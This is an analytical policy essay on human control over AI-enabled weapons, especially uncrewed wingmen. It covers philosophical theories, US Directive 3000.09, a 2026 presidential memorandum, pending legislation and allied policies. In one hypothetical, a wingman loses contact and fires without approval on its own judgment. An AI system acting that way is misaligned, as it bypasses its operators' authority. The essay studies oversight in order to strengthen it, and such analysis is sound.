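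Taking current practice as the standard is risky, because operators may know too little even when a practice is common. Horowitz and Scharre argue, probably correctly, that a definition that forbids widely accepted weapons will not win support. But accepted weapons also go wrong. Horowitz and Scharre mention that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War, killing the pilots.

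Horowitz and Scharre's account of shared responsibility also fits uncrewed wingmen less well than crewed aircraft. They hold that when one person chooses a target and another fires, each is responsible for their own part. A controller who picks a target for a fighter pilot is therefore responsible for that choice. If software picks the target, the pilot is relying on something that cannot be held responsible.

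### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical attempt to deal with this problem is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from an older theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which you control an action in the relevant sense if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is your own. The paper extends this theory to machines with two conditions.

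Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Their tracing condition requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and had a proper moral understanding of what it was doing.

One way to test for tracking is to change the facts and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose that after the pilot approves the shot, new radar data suggest the target is an airliner. If the software cancels the launch, or at least warns the pilot in time, its behaviour responds to the pilot's reason for sparing civilians. If it fires anyway, tracking fails, even though the pilot approved the shot.

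The tracing condition could be met even if the pilot understood very little. The commander who cleared the drones for combat might have known how often they mislabel aircraft and had good grounds for accepting that risk on this mission. On this account, then, the pilot's approval is not enough for meaningful control and may not even be necessary. The account is still not an argument for autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven thought such weapons would fail the tracking condition because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally on a battlefield.

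Wood objects that many things are under our control without tracking our moral reasons. In Wood's example, someone sets an office thermostat, forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting that day. The room gets too cold for the colleague because the thermostat registers only temperature. Wood holds that the thermostat is still under control and that the person who forgot about the colleague is at fault. By the same reasoning, an AI wingman that does not respond to signs of an airliner may still be under the control of a careless pilot.

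This objection shows that tracking mixes the question of whether someone controls a system with the question of whether the system's behaviour turns out to be morally acceptable. But it does not make tracking useless. A defender could say that "meaningful" specifically refers to control that keeps working when circumstances change. Missing a change is a much more serious fault in an armed drone than in a thermostat. Siebert and colleagues have since tried to derive more practical properties from the account.

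Tracing also bears on the dispute about responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, 2022) defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Avoiding them is supposed to be the point of meaningful human control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026) doubt that there is a gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*) disagree, because a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and everyone from the programmer to the commander might truthfully say that they had a limited role and did not foresee the result.

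Many people contribute to a decision to deploy a weapon, but a court needs at least one of them to have had a guilty state of mind. A pilot who gave approval did not necessarily have one, especially if the pilot honestly believed the label on the screen.

### Grades of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two Italian academics, think it is a mistake to search for a single formula for meaningful human control. They begin with the purposes of human control, which are to act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law of war, help establish accountability, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives.

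The wingman's button does some of these jobs better than others. It lets investigators identify who approved the request, and in a formal sense a moral agent made the decision. But a person who approves a request in two seconds without checking it is a poor fail-safe. An air force that cared mostly about having someone to hold accountable could accept an arrangement that stops very few mistakes.

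How much control is necessary depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of control, adapted from a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini | What this could mean for a wingman |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The pilot picks a track and orders the drone to attack it |
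| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The drone lists three tracks and the pilot picks one |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The drone picks one track and requests permission to fire |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The drone announces that it will fire unless the pilot objects |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | The drone fires at anything it classifies as hostile in an area |

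L1 and L2 are the default. Countries could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. For example, L3 might be enough if planners chose the target before the mission, or if the weapon operates in a simple environment and a person confirms that no civilians are there. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5. They also say that learned decision-making makes weapons less predictable, so the requirement should move back towards L1 and L2.

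A wingman that requests permission to fire is at L3, which falls short of this scheme's default, even though many people would regard the arrangement as safe. A shot at an enemy fighter over empty sea might qualify as an exception, but the case for one would be weaker if the drone learned its tactics through reinforcement learning.

L2 may not always be better than L3, though. If there is only one enemy aircraft, a list of suggestions has one entry and the two levels are nearly the same. If there are many, choosing from a list takes more time and attention than answering yes or no. The levels describe how people and software divide the work, not how well the pilot does their share. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by also requiring both training and software that can explain its suggestions.

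Their exception for L4 raises a problem particular to air combat. They would consider L4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, and their examples are systems such as Iron Dome that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. A crewed fighter is also a vehicle with a person in it, so an AI wingman that shoots down a missile heading for its leader seems to fit the exception. The same wording would also cover a wingman that shoots down an enemy fighter because it might launch such a missile, which would kill the enemy pilot.

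### Pilots who supervise several drones

In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers drones that accompany crewed fighters and sees an advantage in having the supervisor nearby. A short radio link is harder to jam than one between continents, and the few seconds it saves may be enough to call off an attack when a civilian appears.

But being close doesn't help a pilot who is too busy to look. For Enemark, meaningful control must include a chance to override the software before an error does harm. As Air Force secretary, Kendall envisaged up to five drones for each fighter. If one of them quickly sent its pilot a list of targets, the pilot might be too rushed to notice that one was a mislabelled civilian aircraft. This would be a failure at L2, one of the levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer.

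Overloaded people also tend to trust software too much, partly because they have no time to do anything else. Enemark calls this trust "forced and therefore false", and thinks it probably explains why Patriot crews sometimes failed to override the system when it identified friendly aircraft as enemies. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament, argues that handing more functions to AI can reduce human control too far even if the weapon never becomes fully autonomous.

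An air force whose pilots cannot keep up with a drone's software could abandon human control, which Enemark considers too dangerous, or slow the software down, which might let the enemy act first. Some military researchers have suggested speeding up the pilot instead, with a brain-computer interface that carries signals between the brain and the drone. Enemark objects that enemies might regard a captured pilot with an implant as still armed, and kill the pilot or remove the device by force. Enemark also argues that a pilot who receives the software's output directly in the brain might stop experiencing it as something separate that the pilot could override. Enemark concludes that air forces should keep requiring drones that people can meaningfully control without such devices.

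The argument about overload is convincing, but Enemark does not measure pilots' workload, so cannot say whether the limit is two drones or ten. Enemark may also dismiss slower software too quickly. An air force could let the drone manoeuvre and evade missiles at full speed and slow down only its requests to fire. The drone would miss some chances to fire, but it would be at much less of a disadvantage than if everything were slowed down.

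### Too vague, or too strict

Critics often complain that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or lead to bad policy if diplomats adopted it anyway. Devitt notes that some people wonder why "control" needs an adjective at all. The light bulb example seems to justify one, because the person in the room has some control over the weapon, but plainly not the kind anyone wants.

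Amoroso and Tamburrini see the ambiguity as partly useful, because governments that could never agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins can at least discuss what people should do. The definitions may also differ less than they seem to. According to Hepworth and colleagues, two reviews found the same four elements in most definitions: trained and well-informed operators, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, predictable and well-tested systems, and a framework for accountability.

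This defence works better for diplomats than for engineers, because "enough time" could mean two seconds or two minutes, and someone designing the wingman's display has to pick a number. The phrase "meaningful human control" has also lost favour in diplomacy. Wood reports that the UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some countries found the older wording too political.

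Wood's main complaint is that the requirement is too strict. If meaningful control requires a person to direct or oversee every individual attack, then no weapon that operates without supervision can satisfy it, and the requirement is a "ban in disguise". It would also forbid some missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, because people can't react fast enough to direct or oversee them.

This criticism of Article 36 is only partly fair. The group openly wanted a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Its 2013 paper also discussed ship-mounted missile defences, where operators are supposed to keep control by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be, but it did not reject this form of control outright, and it accepted that one attack could include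 several targets.

Wood proposes treating limits set before a mission as a form of control. People can choose the weapon's range and armament, the place and time of the attack, which sensors must agree before it fires, and what it must never hit. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when nobody is driving bulldozers. Wood sees the weapon as an extension of the commander's will, even though nobody supervises it after launch. The proposal excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission.

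Wood contrasts this with systems to which people *offload* their will. The main example is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. People who defer to the recommendations make no real choice, even if they formally approve every strike. This reverses the usual ranking, because a wingman that requests permission might be under less meaningful control than a drone that someone sent out alone with carefully chosen limits.

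Wood is right that this could happen, but gives no evidence of how often pilots would defer, and accepts that training and design can make a difference. Prior limits are also harder to rely on in the air than on the ground. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so it may enter a patch of sky that was empty when the commander checked it. An air force could also combine the two approaches by setting strict limits before the mission and still requiring the drone to request permission within them.

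### Command instead of control

If people do their best thinking before a mission, "control" may be the wrong word. Devitt proposes "meaningful human command" instead, using advance care directives as a model. Patients use these to record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Similarly, a commander would use an *advance control directive* to authorise in detail what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow.

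The commander would first work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down a fight that lasts seconds to examine each decision. The directive would then describe the system, its weaknesses, and the conditions and missions it is approved for. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, safety procedures, and the records the system must keep. Consent counts only if it is informed, so a commander whose advisers held back important facts would not be fully responsible for the result.

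Devitt acknowledges the model's weakness. A lot of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that neither patients nor doctors planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not revise what it has agreed to do. This helps with the machine's side of the agreement, but not when a commander has failed to imagine what the enemy would do.

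Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a long-standing military practice in which commanders explain what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates work out how to do it. Under their proposal, a machine could be the subordinate and could pass parts of its task to other machines. They argue that requiring direct human control removes the speed that makes autonomy useful, and may be impossible when an enemy is jamming the link.

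Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Under Horowitz and Scharre's wider definition, a commander who understands a weapon and sets good limits already has meaningful control.

But a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues also shows a difference. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle, with orders to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the road, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well.

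For an ambulance it probably is. But suppose a wingman loses contact while its request to fire is waiting for an answer. If it behaves like the ambulance, it works out what its commander would have wanted and launches the missile before anyone can approve or refuse the shot. Devitt's kind of directive could rule this out in advance by instructing the wingman not to fire if the link fails, but an enemy who learned of that instruction would have a good reason to jam the link.

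## United States rules on human judgment over force

American rules on when a weapon may choose its own target come mainly from Directive 3000.09, an order the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive binds the armed forces and Pentagon officials. It is not a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe it does. It classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, sets design and testing rules for all of them, and requires two extra reviews by senior officials for some. Whether a drone wingman needs those reviews depends on what its pilot can order it to do.

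### Who selects the target

Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the military intends it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

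A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class of targets, such as bombers, does not qualify, and neither does a model of aircraft.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire, and guide the missile. A fire-and-forget missile also counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. This definition covers a long-range shot with an AIM-120, but meeting it does not guarantee that the missile will hit the aircraft the pilot chose.

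The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what the military intends them to do. A wingman whose software can choose targets, but whose operators have orders never to let it, therefore seems to meet both definitions. The directive's flow chart suggests that intended use takes precedence, because a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need the extra reviews.

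Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that the military already fields some weapons that could run autonomously and are semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. A change of orders might be enough to remove the human decision from such a weapon's use. The directive limits who can make that change by requiring the combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior approval without getting it.

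### What every weapon has to allow

The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon must allow commanders or operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define this phrase. Because the requirement applies to the weapon's design and includes commanders, the relevant judgment could come from someone who authorised the mission hours earlier and never saw the target.

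Michael Horowitz, who wrote about meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015, later worked in the Pentagon office that revised the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), he explains the phrase as an informed human decision before the use of force, which keeps someone accountable and keeps the attack lawful. His example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. Horowitz counts both the command to use the gun and the decision to switch modes as human judgment, although nobody approves the individual shots.

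The directive requires the display to show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The display must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A wingman's display that showed a track, the word "hostile" and a button might satisfy all of these requirements. Another paragraph calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand, audit and explain. That could be a reason to show the pilot why the software classified the track as hostile, but the relevant personnel could also be engineers who read the logs the next day.

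The rules on switching functions off do not set a time limit. The nearest equivalent is in the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which an operator must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is sensible for a gun firing at a stream of missiles, but harder to apply to a single shot at the wrong aircraft, where all the damage happens at once.

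The department also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must confirm that they can quickly reprogram the software. After later changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. These duties matter for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) because the Air Force may replace their mission software.

Testing must show that the weapon completes its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator again. A pilot's approval should therefore expire if too much time passes before launch, although the directive leaves the time limit to the system's designers.

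The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It explicitly rejects reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never firing the weapon. This is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly safe, but the directive does not specify an acceptable error rate.

### The belief in a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop," an omission Horowitz says was intentional. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the reissue that the 2012 version lacked the phrase too. For nuclear weapons, however, a 2022 Pentagon policy promises to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions on their use.

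The belief nevertheless persists in the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz would agree if the official meant that some person is always responsible for using a weapon, but the statement is wrong if it meant that a person approves each attack.

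The belief is easier to understand for semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person has to select the target or group. Weapons designed this way avoid the senior reviews, so a programme manager who wants to avoid them has a good reason to keep a person selecting targets, and colleagues may come to think the rules require it.

Borger's statement that CCA operators must authorize weapon release under Pentagon policy is probably an example. The Air Force could withdraw its promise of human approval without violating the directive, but the aircraft would then have to pass review.

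### Two extra reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second.

Before development, these officials must check the design and plans to verify, among other things, that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the weapon works as planned. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail.

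CSIS called this process "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls it a simple checklist based on rules that every weapon already has to meet. Both could be right, because the questions may be familiar but getting three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to answer them can still take a long time. Outsiders can't easily judge how rigorous the reviews are, because the department did not explain how it was carrying them out when reporters repeatedly asked in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

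Research and early prototypes do not need a review. In 2023 Breaking Defense gave CCA as an example of a programme still at that experimental stage. The Air Force has since ordered the aircraft into production, so they are no longer exempt on this ground. Under the directive, any operational use counts as fielding, so an autonomous prototype sent to war would also need a review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 version does not. The change may matter less than it seems, because a separate paragraph still requires lawyers to review every weapon the department buys or modifies.

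Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. Under the 2012 text, a weapon defending a crewed vehicle had to be on board to qualify. The 2023 text also allows "networked" defence, so the weapon can be somewhere else. It also adds an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

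Both changes could help a wingman avoid review. A wingman that shot down a missile heading for its leader would fit fairly well within the exemption for defending crewed vehicles. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is potentially much wider, because it does not require the attack to be fast or large. Read literally, it might cover a wingman that picks out an enemy fighter and shoots it down to protect itself, provided an operator can intervene.

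Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but a fighter is equipment even with a pilot inside. Pentagon lawyers may read the exemptions more narrowly. Otherwise, software that had gone through neither senior review could select and attack a crewed aircraft.

### Three orders to a wingman

Suppose a pilot with one armed wingman sees four enemy bombers on the display, picks one, and orders the wingman to attack it. The wingman is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the order does not trigger senior review.

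The result is probably the same if the software picks the bomber and asks for permission, as it did in the tests at Eglin. The directive lets software suggest targets as long as the operator controls which ones are selected. It does not specify how long the operator must consider a suggestion, so a pilot who approves every one would still seem to count as selecting the targets.

If the pilot approves an attack on all four bombers, the attack is still semi-autonomous and does not need senior review, because the bombers are a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The wingman can decide which bomber to attack first.

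The group might change after the pilot's approval, with two bombers turning away and a transport aircraft joining the other two. The directive does not specify whether the pilot selected a formation or four individual aircraft. It makes more sense to read the approval as covering the four original aircraft, because the pilot knew nothing about the transport. But the software would then have to keep track of which aircraft is which throughout a fight, and radar tracks are easy to confuse when aircraft fly close together.

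If the pilot orders the wingman to attack any bomber it finds in a certain area, the software selects the targets. The wingman is therefore autonomous and would normally need both senior reviews, but the directive does not prohibit this use. Giving the pilot a veto would not change the classification, although it might bring the wingman under one of the defensive exemptions.

| What the wingman is designed to do | Class under the directive | Senior review |
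|---|---|---|
| Attack one aircraft that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Request permission to attack an aircraft that it suggests | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably no |
| Attack a particular flight that the pilot approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any aircraft of a given type in an area | Autonomous | Yes, unless a defensive exemption, earlier approval or waiver applies |
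| Shoot down missiles heading for its leader, with a supervisor able to stop it | Autonomous | Probably no |
| Switch between attacking selected targets and choosing its own | Autonomous | Yes, with the same exceptions |

The classification depends on what the designers and buyers intend the aircraft to do, so the reviews should happen long before a pilot gives any of these orders. An approved aircraft needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, missions or targets takes it substantially beyond what the officials approved. New mission software might require one, but an update that improved the aircraft's manoeuvring probably would not.

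Horowitz imagines a later generation of CCA that has permission to attack enemy bombers in a war zone and fires once it has identified them, a case much like the last of the three orders. The commander who authorised the mission would supply the human judgment and be accountable for the result. Horowitz calls this harder than the case of a missile, but he thinks software can learn to recognise ships and aircraft much more reliably than it can tell whether a person is a combatant.

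He is probably right about the sensors. But the commander in this example could satisfy the American standard without knowing that a particular bomber exists. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put this at the lowest of their five levels of control, which they rule out. Wood might accept it if the commander had set good limits. According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

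### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. If an enemy jammed the link after the wingman had asked for permission to fire, the wingman would therefore have had to hold its fire.

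The 2023 text omits that sentence and does not replace it with another rule on lost communications. Jamming and poor communications appear only in a list of possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures, but the directive does not specify what the aircraft should do when the link goes down.

The change is smaller than it looks. If the wingman fires without receiving an answer, no person has selected the target, so it has acted as an autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, an aircraft that the military intends to behave this way would normally need senior review. The 2012 rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and officials could have approved a weapon that did not meet it.

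Under both versions, a wingman could also finish an attack that the pilot had ordered before the link failed. Neither version required the wingman to keep a working link so that the pilot could change their mind.

Still, the 2012 sentence was useful because engineers could easily test for compliance by cutting the link and checking whether the aircraft attacked any new targets. Under the 2023 text, they have to work out the right behaviour from the definitions, and a developer might overlook it or interpret it differently. Horowitz does not explain why the sentence was deleted, but he argues that jamming makes autonomous weapons more necessary, since the US military expects to fight without reliable communications in the Indo-Pacific. A rule requiring uncrewed aircraft to hold fire when jammed would fit badly with that plan.

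### The 2026 presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by about 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster.

The memorandum also requires that this AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliable systems perform as required under given conditions, and robust ones keep performing when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary.

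This definition of controllability improves on the control engineers' version in one way, by requiring that someone be able to see what the system is doing. But it does not specify who that person is or how quickly the correction must work. A pilot needs to be able to act before a wingman fires its missile, but engineers who fixed the wingman's software a week after it shot down the wrong aircraft would also have monitored an outcome and taken corrective action.

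The memorandum covers the government's control over its AI systems in more detail. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or make important changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

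Under this rule, a supplier of CCA mission software should not be able to switch the software off remotely during a war. The military has an interest in this because a pilot cannot control a wingman whose software has stopped working. The rule still allows the military to have its own off switch, but it removes a possible safeguard. A supplier that discovered its software was misidentifying airliners would have to persuade the government to ground the aircraft.

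The memorandum does not require a person to approve attacks. It calls for an updated directive that ensures AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording could lead to stronger rules on AI systems obeying a pilot's orders, or it could mainly mean that generals, not software companies, decide how the military uses AI.

### The missing update

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated directive. It may have finished an unreleased version, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. For now, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the update will restore the rule on lost communications, loosen the reviews or change very little.

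The new text could also cover more kinds of software. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, if a program on the ground chose a target and sent it to a wingman's pilot for approval, the wingman would be semi-autonomous, and the directive might not apply at all to the program that made the most important judgment.

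In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. If it succeeds, many more commanders will have to apply the directive's definitions, probably with less time for each case.

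### The dispute with Anthropic

The ban on companies disabling military AI followed a public dispute over who may limit its use. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. It wanted to keep contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not plan to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

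The dispute was about language models, not the software that flies CCA. But it showed that the Pentagon would not let a supplier impose a fixed rule against fully autonomous weapons, even while it said it had no plan to break that rule. NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic. Its ban on companies being able to "prevent use of" military AI seems aimed at technical switches, though a broad reading might also cover contract terms like Anthropic's.

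### What Congress is considering

A law would be harder to change than a directive. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving these weapons and about its AI safety tests.

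Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The Senate committee responsible for the bill had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

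Congress had not finished the bill by late October. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong safeguards in the final version, and Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, described Congress as still considering them.

The Senate bill takes its main phrase from the directive and, as NOTUS notes, does not explain what the judgment would involve either. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own policy, but it could probably still decide that a commander who sends out a wingman to hunt bombers has exercised enough judgment. The reporting requirements might matter more in practice, because Congress would learn about failures that the Pentagon might otherwise keep secret.

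### A flexible standard or a fixed rule

Supporters of a flexible standard argue, much as Wood does, that requiring a human to approve every shot would forbid defences such as the Phalanx's automatic mode. Such a rule could also leave American aircraft unable to respond when an enemy jams their communication links. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months.

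Horowitz adds that people who wrongly believe the rules are strict are already holding back useful weapons. He has a stake in this argument, since his office revised the directive.

Critics reply that the Pentagon can interpret "appropriate" however it needs to. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Critics can also point out that the Pentagon writes and applies the standard, grants the waivers and decides what the public learns about the results.

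The case for flexibility is weaker against a narrow rule than against one that would cover every weapon. Congress could, for example, require a person to select any crewed aircraft, or any specific group of them, before an uncrewed fighter attacks them, and forbid the fighter to attack new targets after it loses contact. Under that rule, the Phalanx could still defend its ship, and an uncrewed wingman could still shoot down missiles, finish an attack that a pilot had ordered, or fly home.

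Horowitz might accept part of this. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions about using force. He would probably object to the restriction on new targets, because an enemy could protect its bombers by jamming the link. That is a real military disadvantage, and its size depends on how often the link would fail and how many good shots the wingman would miss as a result.

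## Rules in other countries and at the United Nations

Most other governments have also chosen a flexible standard over a fixed rule for every attack. Each government has its own phrase for what people should do. The phrases are easier to compare if we ask who has to decide, when they have to decide, and whether an aircraft could fail a test of compliance.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. A pilot who approves an AI wingman's shots would therefore meet the requirement. A commander might also meet it by sending the wingman to look for bombers in a certain area, even with no further contact until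 it lands.

The ministry has also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But if setting limits counts as human involvement, that statement rules out very little, because no sensible air force would send out a weapon without limits. In 2013, Article 36 made much the same complaint about British policy.

Project teams have more detailed duties under JSP 936, a rulebook on "dependable" AI that the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They have to assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life and refer the serious ones to more senior people. The main branches of the ministry also appoint senior officers to answer for their use of AI. An auditor could check whether these rules had been followed, but they would not help the auditor decide whether two seconds is long enough for a pilot to judge a target.

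NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. The one closest to controllability is governability. Under this principle, an AI system should allow appropriate interaction between people and machines. People should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

Testers could check part of NATO's principle by ordering an AI wingman to break off and timing its response, but NATO sets no time limit. The principle also calls for stopping the aircraft only when its software does something unintended, which is too narrow for air combat. If another aircraft supplies a false track and the wingman attacks it as designed, the software has done nothing unintended, but the pilot still needs to stop the attack. NATO leaves its members to apply its principles to their own aircraft, though in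 2023 one of its review boards began work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

### France and Germany

France renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partially autonomous ones. The distinction comes from a 2021 opinion by the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French defence minister. A fully autonomous weapon in this sense could change its own operating rules beyond the framework people had set, and could decide to act without any human assessment of the situation. A commander may assign a partially autonomous weapon to identify and engage targets, as long as it stays within the framework people have set for it.

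France defines fully autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the United States defines autonomous ones. An AI wingman ordered to attack any bomber in an area is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and needs senior review, but France could class it as partially autonomous. France gives up little by renouncing weapons that rewrite their own orders, since commanders have no use for them.

The French line has one practical advantage in that engineers can test for part of it by checking whether mission software can alter its own limits in flight. Passing would show only that the limits were fixed. Software that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning but stopped learning before take-off would pass, while software that kept learning during a fight might not.

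Germany has not published an equally detailed definition. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely outside human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. German officials have applied the same idea to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish plan for a crewed fighter that flies with drones called remote carriers. They have said that a person will remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but not whether this person would approve each shot or only the mission.

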